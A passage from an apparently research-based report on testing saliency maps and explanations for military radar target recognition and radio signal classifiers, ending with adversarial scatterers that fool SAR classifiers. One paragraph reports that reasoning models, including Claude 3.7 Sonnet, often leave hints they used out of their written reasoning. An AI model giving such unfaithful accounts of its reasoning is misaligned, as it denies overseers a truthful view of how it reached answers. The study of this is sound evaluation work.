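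Passing the scrambling test proves little on its own. A method that drew random noise, with different noise for each set of weights, would pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative maps score well on it. They also found that the test can be too harsh. Scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and features that were strong there will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the original failures may be artefacts of the tasks. If an image contains one object on an empty background, two very different networks may both depend on that object, so faithful maps of the two could look alike.

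*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, and the results depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. A developer of ATR software would therefore have to repeat the tests on their own network, because a method that passes on Inception v3 may fail on another network.

### Maps that follow prominent features

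Scrambled networks are artificial, but working networks show a similar problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of a set of pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a spurious cue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was useless for telling them apart. The third had no watermarks.

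Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a cue. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time on similar pictures, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then drew maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, and divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whether the network relied on the watermark, had seen it equally often on both animals, or had never seen it. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained 2 or 3%.

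These maps may still be faithful. A network trained on images with watermarks on both animals may have to process the watermarks to discount them, and a watermark may disrupt a network trained without any. But the maps hardly help a tester determine whether the network picks the label because of the watermark.

Some of the methods were also sensitive to an arbitrary choice about how to store the picture. Computers usually store bright pixels as high numbers. When Clark and colleagues reversed this and retrained the networks, the pictures looked the same and accuracy changed little, but three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. One of the three, Integrated Gradients, did so only for networks whose training pictures included watermarks.

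The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM or LIME, so it doesn't settle the dispute about clutter. But it suggests caution with radar, because the vehicle is usually the brightest thing in a SAR chip, and a method that favours high pixel values will tend to highlight it even if the network depends on the grass around it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Supporters of saliency maps can cite cases in which a map exposed a real fault. In the best-known case, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a saliency method on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in images of one class. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings and found that it highlights watermarks regardless, so the map may have been right by coincidence. Even so, it usefully prompted the researchers to check the watermark.

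Adebayo and others created a similar fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so a network could learn the backgrounds instead of the animals. The saliency methods they tried could reveal the problem. However, people who looked at the maps convincingly rejected networks with other faults but not this one, which they judged mainly by its predictions.

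Some spurious cues, such as a sky behind every bird, are easy to suspect. In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations help users find cues they do not already suspect. They planted cues in training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested saliency maps and two other families of explanation. None was effective at revealing a cue unknown to the user, especially one that was not a visible object, such as a slight blur of the background. Saliency maps also raised false alarms by indicating a spurious cue in networks that did not use one.

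The brightness of the grass in MSTAR is much more like a blur than a watermark. It has no shape or particular location, so an analyst who didn't already suspect it would find nothing odd on the saliency map.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It measures how well one could tell from the explanations alone whether a network relies on a planted cue. It finds that the explanations often contain a good deal of information about the cue, but in a form people usually can't see. Software that compared thousands of maps might therefore find a fault that an analyst would miss. This would help a developer more than an operator, who has only one image and one map.

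### Removing pixels and watching the confidence

Another kind of test changes the image instead of the network. If a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, removing the top-ranked parts first should quickly reduce the network's confidence. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the image removed, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve when the parts are added back to an empty image, top-ranked first, so a higher score is better.

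Suppose a network is 90% confident that a picture divided into four patches shows a tank. Map A ranks the patches, from most to least important, as turret, hull, tracks and grass. Map B ranks them in reverse.

| Patches removed | Confidence in "tank", map A | Confidence in "tank", map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

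The area is calculated by averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the four results. Map A's deletion score of 0.30 is lower than map B's 0.65, so map A is the better account of this network. Insertion with map A restores the turret first, and the confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, which gives a score of 0.65. Map B's insertion score is 0.30.

The test works only if confidence falls because the turret has been removed. As with occlusion, the filler itself can also lower confidence. If confidence drops to 0.10 as soon as any patch turns black, both maps score 0.20 and the test can't separate the good map from the bad one.

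Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found almost exactly this with breast MRI scans, which their network sorted into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network was a transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine them, so the researchers could remove a patch without filler by blocking attention to it. They compared this method with three fillers. The table gives deletion scores for a random order of patches, for Grad-CAM and for HiResCAM, a close variant of Grad-CAM.

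| How patches were removed | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Attention blocked | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

When patches are blacked out, HiResCAM looks no better than chance and Grad-CAM barely better, but both are clearly better than chance when attention is blocked instead. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans, which helps explain the difference, since using the darkest value in each scan separated the methods nearly as well as blocking attention did.

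This was one medical task, and the network was right on only 57% of the test scans. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also tried several ways of removing pixels, including blur and noise, and report that the trends in their scores stayed the same. So the filler doesn't always matter, but a tester has to try more than one to find out. The convolutional networks usually used for SAR have no attention to block, so their testers have to choose a filler.

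Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing maps with outlines drawn by experts. This measures plausibility, but the tester must choose a cut-off for how strong a shade counts as highlighted, and that choice can change how methods rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. LIME ranked fourth for overlap with the lesion when the cut-off was 30% of the maximum, and first when it was 70%.

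A more direct test uses images built so that the right explanation is known. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that two explanations can score similarly on matching a model's output and still give inconsistent accounts of it. They build on an earlier set of artificial birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings. A tester can remove the wings cleanly, measure how far the network's score falls, and compare that drop with the importance the map gives the wings. Radar simulators might allow the same test for vehicles and their gun barrels, although simulated image chips lack much of the clutter that causes problems in real ones.

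### The same map for two labels

An analyst who has to identify a tank often needs to know why the software labeled it as one type rather than another. Many saliency maps can't show this because they look nearly the same for both labels.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four networks that classify ordinary photographs. For each correctly classified image, the researchers drew one map for the network's first choice and one for its second, kept the top 5% of pixels on each and measured the overlap. A method passed if there was good evidence that the typical overlap was below half. This test was lenient, because two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of those pixels.

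Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. On the fourth, DenseNet-201, all five methods passed when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the last convolutional layer, but four of them, including Grad-CAM, failed when the maps came from the final normalisation layer.

Their own method, CASE, removes what the competing labels have in common. It takes the gradient *γ* for the chosen label and the average gradient *γ̄* for the three labels that the network most often confuses with it, and subtracts the part of *γ* that points in the same direction as *γ̄*:

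*γ*′ = *γ* − (⟨*γ*, *γ̄*⟩ / ‖*γ̄*‖²) *γ̄*

CASE, which was designed for this purpose, passed on all four networks, as expected. But on one network, VGG-19, covering the pixels CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence less than covering those ranked highest by three of the older methods. The parts of an image that distinguish two labels are therefore not always the parts that most affect the network's confidence.

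Saliency maps for two classes can look nearly identical and both be faithful. Suppose a classifier has to choose between a T-72 and a T-62. The turret adds 4 points to the raw score of each, and the spacing of the road wheels adds 1 point to "T-72" and 0.5 to "T-62". The totals are 5 and 4.5, which softmax converts to 62% and 38%. An accurate map of either score is brightest on the turret, but the turret has no effect on the choice. The choice depends on the wheel spacing, which looks faint on both maps.

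Elisha and colleagues distinguish two questions a saliency map might answer, "why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?". Deletion and insertion scores test only answers to the first, because they track the model's confidence in a single label. To test an answer to the second, Elisha and colleagues remove the parts of the image that supposedly favour one label over the other and measure how the gap between the model's confidence in the two labels changes.

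When one mistake would be especially dangerous, it may be better to test the network's resistance to that mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a stop sign that a car might misread as a 60 km/h sign. The software ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards the dangerous label. It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that changing those pixels by up to a chosen amount *ε* would not make the network choose the dangerous label. The proof holds if the current label's lowest possible score is still above the dangerous label's highest possible score.

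In target recognition, the dangerous alternative might be a civilian truck. The proof would cover only small changes to the chosen pixels and would start from whatever label the network had given, so it could hold even if the network had mislabeled the truck. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters, traffic signs and a system for steering aircraft on the ground, which are all simpler than recognizing a vehicle under trees.

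### A mathematical limit

Better methods can fix some of these faults, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that there is a limit to what complete and linear methods can do. This large family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for a baseline. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their explanations. For most neural networks, someone who uses importance values from such a method to infer how the network would respond to a change in the input may do no better than guessing at random.

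Suppose two networks score a chip by the brightness of a single patch. Both give a score of 0 when the patch is black and 1 at its actual brightness. Completeness requires the patch's importance to be 1 in both networks, so their explanations are identical. But if the patch gets slightly brighter, the first network's score rises, while the second's, which peaked at a lower brightness, falls.

The theorems don't show that such maps always mislead, and they don't cover every method. A plain gradient would distinguish these two networks, although it can't be used to predict the effect of a large change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know, changing the input accordingly and running the network again.

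### What this means for verifying a target

Suppose the software labels a vehicle "T-72" and the saliency map highlights the vehicle. It could still be a T-62, because a network can use the right part of the image and still misclassify it. The map for "T-62" might have looked the same, so the map is not evidence that the network can distinguish the two. Some methods would also have highlighted the vehicle regardless of what the network had learned, because the vehicle is bright and has sharp edges.

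*Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems* (Buhrmester, Muench and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of criticism to target recognition. It assesses existing explanation methods for ATR, describes the limitations of post-hoc methods, and sets out ways to make explanations more robust.

Despite these results, maps are useful to testers because they suggest what to check. If the map for a supposed tank highlights a caption in the corner of the picture, the network may be relying on the caption, and a tester can check by cropping it out and running the network again. False alarms matter little because each check takes little work. But it would be a mistake to count a map that looks right as a passed test. A tester can find out whether a network depends on the ground around a target by changing the ground, as Li and colleagues did with MSTAR, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

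Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, can give their reasons in words. Asked why a vehicle is a T-72, such a model might mention the rounded turret and the long gun. This is easier to read than an overlay but no more certain to reflect how the model reached its answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, planted misleading cues in the questions or the images and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. Even models built for reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the images, though the models mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Explicit text cues still often go unmentioned. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to text questions, and when Claude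 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an analyst can test a written reason in the same way as a map. If the model cites the gun, the analyst can cover the gun in the image and see whether the label changes.

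## Explaining classifiers of radio and radar signals

Most people cannot recognise parts of a recorded radio signal by eye, as they can with a photograph, so explaining a signal classifier first requires turning the signal into something an expert can read. Researchers have tried coloured plots and a short list of properties that engineers already use to sort signals.

### What the receiver records

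A transmitter sends information by varying a steady wave. At any moment the wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. A receiver captures both by recording a pair of numbers, the in-phase value *I* and the quadrature value *Q*, often millions of times a second. Each pair marks a point on a plane. The amplitude is the point's distance from the centre and the phase is its angle:

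*A* = √(*I*² + *Q*²), *φ* = arctan(*Q*/*I*)

If *I* is 3 and *Q* is 4, the amplitude is 5 and the phase is about 53°.

Modulation is how the transmitter varies the wave. In QPSK, a common digital scheme, the transmitter sends one of four phases at a time, and each phase stands for two bits. On a plot of *I* against *Q*, called a constellation diagram, a clean QPSK signal keeps returning to four reference points on a circle. BPSK has two reference points, on opposite sides of the centre, and 8PSK has eight on a circle. 16QAM and 64QAM vary the amplitude as well as the phase and have 16 and 64 points.

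A modulation classifier takes a short run of these pairs, often 128, and identifies the modulation scheme. An emitter classifier identifies the source, which may be a type of radar or one particular transmitter. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists jamming, eavesdropping, locating transmitters and demodulating an adversary's communications among the military uses of this kind of sensing. Demodulating a signal, which means recovering its message, requires knowing the modulation. The type of radar determines which countermeasures will protect a unit, according to *Radar Emitter Classification with Attribute-specific Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Identifying the particular transmitter helps analysts follow one radar among several similar ones, and could expose a transmitter that imitates a known one.

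If a saliency map marks samples 41 to 47 of a recording as important, an analyst who looks them up will find seven pairs of numbers that mean nothing on their own. The same symbol can also produce different pairs in different recordings, because a phase difference between transmitter and receiver rotates the constellation. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that people find features in radar signals harder to understand than those in images. In their survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider raw saliency insufficient for radio tasks unless someone links it to things radio engineers work with, such as modulation patterns.

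### Colouring the constellation

One way to make that link is to draw the saliency map on the constellation diagram. In *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this with a class activation vector, which weights each sample from 0 to 1 by its importance to the label. They plot each sample as a point, coloured from yellow to red by weight. They also draw a green line between consecutive samples whose weights are both above 0.4, so the plot shows how the signal moved.

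The method for calculating the weights depends on the network. For convolutional networks, the weights come from applying Grad-CAM to the row of samples and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1.

A recurrent network reads the samples in order and carries a memory from one to the next, so it has no comparable feature maps. For this type, Huang and colleagues search for the samples whose removal does most damage to the label. If *x* is the signal and *w* the vector of weights, the altered signal is

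*x*′ = (1 − *w*) ∘ *x* + *ξw*

where ∘ multiplies the two sample by sample. A weight of 0 leaves a sample alone, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the filler *ξ*, which they set at 0.01. The software then looks for the weights that minimise

*y*(*x*′) + *λ*₁ Σ|*w*ᵢ| + *λ*₂ Σ|*w*ᵢ₊₁ − *w*ᵢ|³

Here *y*(*x*′) is the probability that the network still gives the original label. The second term penalises large weights, so only the most damaging samples keep them. The third penalises sudden jumps between neighbouring samples. Without these penalties, the search can produce patterns with no physical meaning. Huang and colleagues compared pictures and set *λ*₁ to 0.0001 and *λ*₂ to 0.001, partly because these values gave results smooth enough to suit a physical explanation. The maps therefore look plausible partly because of this choice.

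Huang and colleagues trained three networks on RadioML2016.10a, a public set of simulated signals with 11 modulations and 128 samples per signal. On the cleanest signals, the convolutional network LeNet classified about 86% correctly, while ResNet, also convolutional, and a recurrent network each classified about 92% correctly. For BPSK and QPSK, LeNet's maps highlighted the signal's path between reference points, and ResNet's highlighted its movement around them. The recurrent network's maps highlighted samples close to the reference points. Huang and colleagues describe the recurrent network's pattern as similar to the knowledge of human experts, since an engineer would also recognise QPSK by its four points. They based this comparison on their own reading of the maps and didn't ask any experts.

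The contrast between the networks may also come from the methods. Grad-CAM produces smooth bands of importance, while the search penalises every extra sample it marks, so it tends to leave a few isolated points. Running the search on ResNet would have helped to separate the effect of the method from that of the network, but the search failed to converge there.

The plots are more convincing when they explain a mistake. In one example, LeNet mislabelled a 16QAM signal as 8PSK, and the green lines on its plot formed a ring. The reference points of 8PSK lie on a circle, so an engineer can see why the network might have confused the two signal types. To confirm this explanation, someone would have to alter the samples on the ring and run the network again.

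Short recordings cause a similar error. When Huang and colleagues cut each signal in half and retrained ResNet on the 64-sample pieces, its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. In one QPSK signal, the first half moved between only two of the four reference points, and the network classified it as BPSK. The second half kept most of the pattern, and the network classified it correctly.

This happens partly because a short message may, by chance, not use all four QPSK points. The digital signals in the dataset have eight samples per symbol, so a full recording holds about 16 symbols and half of one about eight. If the message is random, eight QPSK symbols will miss at least two of the four points about once in 43 recordings, and 16 symbols about once in 11,000. An analyst who knew this could distrust a "BPSK" label on a very short recording. But the analyst could see the missing points on an ordinary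 constellation diagram, without the colours.

### Predicting concepts before the label

Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a classifier that uses the terms experts use to describe signals. A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks in a row. The first takes the raw signal and estimates a few properties that a person has defined in advance. The second picks the label from those estimates alone.

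Their model estimates five concepts. Four are yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the signal is analogue and whether it varies the amplitude, the phase or the frequency. The fifth is based on the order of the modulation, which is the number of different symbols it can send, and equals 1/log₂(order). For analogue signals, which have no order, it is 0. These definitions give the following target values:

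| Modulation | Analogue | Amplitude | Phase | Frequency | Order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| QPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8PSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 16QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| FSK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowband FM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

FSK is a digital scheme that switches between frequencies, and AM and FM are the analogue schemes used in broadcast radio. The model also has a ninth class for noise.

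In an invented example, a receiver picks up a 64QAM signal and passes 128 pairs of *I* and *Q* to the first network, which outputs 0.03, 0.98, 0.96, 0.02 and 0.22. The first four values mean that the signal is almost certainly digital and varies in amplitude and phase, but not frequency. The fifth, the order value, should be 0.17, but 0.22 is slightly closer to the 0.25 of 16QAM, so the second network wrongly labels the signal 16QAM. The analyst can still see from the concepts which part of the label to doubt. The evidence for some kind of QAM is strong, but an order value of 0.22 corresponds to about 23 symbols, which fits neither scheme well. This kind of mistake is realistic because 16QAM and 64QAM were the main source of confusion for every model that Wong and McPherson tested.

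They trained the model in three ways. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's estimates, including any errors. In joint training, both networks learn at once, with label errors weighted at 30% and concept errors at 70%. They compared the model with an ordinary network that predicts the label directly from the signal. All the signals were simulated, and the second test used signals that were noisier or cleaner than those in training.

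| Model | Accuracy, familiar noise levels | Accuracy, unfamiliar noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.22% | 68.36% |
| Independent | 86.67% | 71.51% |
| Sequential | 86.93% | 70.37% |
| Joint | 87.24% | 68.80% |

Using the concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy here, although the one-point gain is small enough that another training run might reverse it. Joint training gave the best accuracy at familiar noise levels but the worst concept estimates. Its order values for 16QAM and 64QAM merged into a single range, so an analyst would get less help with the pair that is hardest to tell apart. A jointly trained model's estimates may also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. The second network receives decimals rather than yes-or-no answers, so the first could learn to encode "64QAM" as a slightly higher phase value, whatever the signal's actual phase.

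Even accurate concepts explain only a small part of the calculation. The first network has about 9.8 million parameters and the second about 5,000, so nearly all of the processing happens before the concepts appear. The model doesn't show what in the signal made it estimate that the phase varies. When the concepts agree with the label, they add little, because anyone who knows what 16QAM is could list them from the label. They are most useful when they disagree with the label or fall between two values.

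Wong and McPherson also suggest that the design could classify modulations absent from its training data, because an engineer can write down the concepts for a new scheme without recordings of it. For 32QAM, the concepts would be 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0.20, and someone could retrain the small second network on that description. But Wong and McPherson left the retraining for later and tested only the first network's estimates on six new schemes. It still did well on the analogue, amplitude and phase questions, but less well on frequency and order. It had the most trouble with wideband FM and with GFSK and MSK, two variants of FSK.

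Retraining couldn't have solved the problem for four of the six schemes, because each has the same five concept values as another scheme. GFSK and MSK match FSK because all three are digital, vary the frequency and have an order of 2. Wideband FM matches narrowband FM, and the new version of AM matches the old one. Only 16PSK and 32QAM have values of their own, so the model would need more concepts to name the other four.

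### Fingerprints that belong to something else

Identifying a particular transmitter is a different problem, because two radios of the same model can use identical modulation. Small manufacturing flaws distinguish them. *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) lists the parts of the transmitter that a signal passes through, including the oscillator, power amplifier and antenna, and explains that their imperfections leave a fingerprint on the signal. One example is a slight mismatch between the *I* and *Q* channels. High-quality hardware has fewer such flaws, and Wong and colleagues note that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap consumer devices.

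The receiver has flaws of its own, and walls, weather and distance also change the signal. A classifier trained on recordings from a single receiver on one day may learn to recognize any of these effects instead of the transmitter. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small change in the receiver's imperfections cut accuracy by about 20%. This is the same kind of problem as the grass in MSTAR, except that nobody can see these effects by looking at the signal.

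The drop can be much larger. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026) reports that under conditions outside its training data, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76% to 7% on one of six sets of recordings, from 96% to 66% on another, and from 82% to 70% on a third. It also proposes a model with a built-in explanation based on shapelets, short stretches of signal that the model learns to look for. Different devices match different shapelets, and an analyst can see where each match occurs. On one dataset, most of the shapelets came from the *I* values and hardly any from *Q*, perhaps because the task was so easy that the model needed only half the signal. But a match doesn't show whether the transmitter or the receiver gave that stretch of signal its shape.

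A classifier may also recognise the model of a device instead of the individual unit. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, grouped 134 Wi-Fi devices by chip generation and tested whether software could identify the generation of devices it had not been trained on. The software scored higher with the real groups than with any of 999 random groupings of the same sizes. This suggests that devices of the same generation have similarities in their signals, although these could come from where the devices were placed or when they were recorded. If the similarities come from the hardware, a classifier could score well on a mixed collection of radars and still fail to separate two of the same model.

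White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, released radar-like recordings that let researchers test for these mistakes. They bought 12 identical software-controlled radios in one batch and recorded them in a chamber that suppresses reflections. Four receiver channels with different antenna and amplifier combinations captured every pulse. They repeated the session the next day, and again after warming the radios on a 70 °C hot plate. A network trained and tested on one channel in one session identified the radios almost perfectly when the signal was strong, but did little better than guessing when noise was as strong as the signal. White and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the network still works on another channel or the next day, which a military user would need to know.

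### An explanation that helped to find a shortcut

Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025), in *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*, used saliency maps to find out what ORACLE, a well-known radio fingerprinting network, had learned. ORACLE identified six nearly identical radios with 99.7% accuracy. When the researchers altered the test signals without retraining the network, rotating the phase or shifting the frequency slightly made almost no difference. ORACLE did badly when they weakened the signal as distance would, buried it in noise or replaced it with noise. These last three changes all affect the signal's power, so the researchers suspected that ORACLE relied on power.

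They then adapted Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to rows of samples and used it to draw saliency maps. The maps should highlight a transmission and ignore the noise before it, and they did when the noise was weak. When the noise was as strong as the transmission, the maps also highlighted parts of the noise, although the network didn't mistake it for a device. This strengthened the suspicion that the network relied on power, so they generated random noise with the power level of one particular radio. ORACLE labelled the noise as that radio, and the same thing happened with 100 randomly chosen test signals.

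The shortcut would matter in the field because received power changes whenever a transmitter moves. The classifier could mistake a radio that has moved closer for a different one, and an adversary could imitate a known radio without copying any of its flaws.

The altered signals suggested that the network was using power before anyone drew a saliency map, and the matched noise proved it. The map was useful, but an analyst who had only the map might have overlooked the highlighted noise, because the labels were still correct at that stage. Adding a class for noise reduced the mislabelling of noise to less than 1%. The network may still use power to tell real transmitters apart, so a tester would have to vary the transmitters' distances to check.

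### Combining radio with video

Some systems combine signals with images, and a saliency map can show which sensor mattered. Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*, tracked vehicles in a US Air Force dataset whose scenarios are meant to deceive the viewer. In one, a vehicle drives into a garage and another of the same model drives out. The camera can't reveal the switch, but passive receivers, which pick up radio energy without transmitting any, might.

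Vakil and colleagues turned the *I* and *Q* values into histograms. A network that used only these histograms performed close to chance, and its saliency maps were blank. They therefore laid each histogram over the matching video frame and trained a network on the combined image. When the tracked vehicle was in view, the maps mostly highlighted the video. When the vehicle was hidden, they highlighted the radio data more often, alone or together with the video.

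Vakil and colleagues sorted the maps into categories by hand, which they acknowledge was subjective, and the pattern they found was the one they expected. An operator might find it useful to know that a label depends on radio data alone, but a highlighted histogram doesn't show what in the radio data mattered. With the overlay, the network also performed worse than their earlier ones, which kept the two inputs separate.

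### No evidence yet from signal analysts

Xiao and colleagues say explainable AI for wireless systems is still in its early stages. Most researchers have applied methods designed for images or text with little attention to what the signals mean. For many of the modulation classifiers in their survey, Xiao and colleagues suggest an explanation method, such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, but report no test of it. They also warn that some methods take too much computation for systems that must respond in real time. This could rule out the search that Huang and colleagues used, since it runs the network many times for each signal.

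None of these studies reports a test with signal analysts. Huang and colleagues, Wong and McPherson, and Vakil and colleagues all judged their explanations themselves. Researchers could test the concept bottleneck fairly easily by giving analysts the same recordings with and without the five concept values and comparing overreliance and underreliance in the two conditions.

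## Deceived classifiers and manipulated explanations

The failures described so far were accidents, but an opponent has good reason to cause them on purpose. An adversarial input is an image or signal that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The saliency map of such an image may look odd, which could warn the operator, or it may look normal. Someone may also have altered the classifier itself so that its explanations of genuine images mislead.

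### Why one label can come with many maps

A saliency map of an MSTAR chip can have 16,384 values, one for each pixel. The label is one choice from a short list, so knowing it leaves almost all of those values undetermined.

Suppose a network's score for "tank" is the larger of two pixels' brightness values, *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.49, the score is 0.50 and a gradient map gives all the importance to *a*. Swapping the two values leaves the score at 0.50 but moves all the importance to *b*, and nobody looking at the image would notice a change of 0.01. Real networks contain many operations that switch between inputs like this, so a tiny change to an image can change the map substantially without affecting the label.

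Different networks can also agree on every label and have different maps. Suppose two pixels, *a* and *b*, are equally bright in every real image. Networks that compute 2*a*, 2*b* and 101*a* − 99*b* then give every real image the same score, so no accuracy test on real images can tell them apart. Their gradient maps differ, however. The map marks only *a* for the first network and only *b* for the second, and for the third it gives *a* a large positive value and *b* a large negative one. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves this more generally. Real images are a small part of all mathematically possible images, and a model's maker can freely choose how its score changes in directions that lead out of that part.

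So an opponent can fool a classifier without disturbing its maps, but some attacks do leave traces. If adding a few points changes a label, those points must strongly influence the scores, and a faithful map should highlight them.

### Reflectors attached to a vehicle

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tried to find such points in radar images. Several earlier attacks on SAR classifiers adjusted individual pixels, which would require breaking into the radar system. An opponent could more practically attach scatterers to a vehicle, which are objects that reflect radar differently from the vehicle. Ye and colleagues simulated this by adding one, two or three scatterers to MSTAR chips, producing 500 altered images for each number. They tested three classifiers.

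The classifiers were Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single fixed value. The software runs the network several times with different weights from these ranges and averages the results. If the runs disagree, the image is probably unlike the training data. Ye and colleagues measure the disagreement as

uncertainty = *H*(average output) − average of *H*(each run's output)

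where *H* is the entropy, which is 0 when the output is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two labels. If one run is 99% confident in "tank" and another is 99% confident in "truck", the average is an even split with an entropy of 1. Each run has an entropy of only 0.08, so the uncertainty is 0.92. If both runs are evenly split, the uncertainty is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous.

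When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm and draws a saliency map marking a fixed number of the most influential pixels. The table gives the range across the three classifiers.

| Scatterers added | Classifier accuracy | Scatterers found, 10 pixels marked | 50 pixels marked | 100 pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1–98.4% | | | |
| 1 | 37.8–47.7% | 54.7–73.6% | 81.3–90.7% | 88.7–94.4% |
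| 2 | 15.5–22.2% | 33.5–50.5% | 63.9–77.9% | 77.3–86.3% |
| 3 | 8.0–17.1% | 23.5–36.3% | 54.9–67.0% | 68.9–79.6% |

These maps are much better than random marks, since 50 pixels are only 0.65% of the 88 × 88 images the classifiers received. An operator could use them to decide where to look, then compare the marked places with an earlier image of the same vehicle, if one exists, or ask for another radar pass from a different angle.

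The operator could not tell which marks were scatterers. With one scatterer and 50 marked pixels, most of the marks probably fall on something else. The map also marks 50 pixels on an image with no scatterers. Ye and colleagues tested the maps only on altered images, so their results don't show whether the map of an ordinary image would look different. Finding a scatterer also doesn't reveal the correct label. The maps work worst against the strongest attack. If the software finds each of three scatterers independently, 50 marks will include all three in only 17 to 30% of images.

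The maps come from a version of Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. The method may therefore mark scatterers partly because they are bright and isolated. The maps would still help to find the scatterers, but they would be weaker evidence that the scatterers caused the wrong label. No analysts took part in the experiment.

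The alarm caught 66 to 86% of altered images when Ye and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of unaltered ones, and 81 to 92% when they allowed 20%. Half of their images were altered, far more than an operator would expect to see. If 10 images in 1,000 were altered, the 20% setting would give 8 or 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Ye and colleagues also set the threshold with examples of the same attack, and an opponent may use a different one.

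### When the map looks normal

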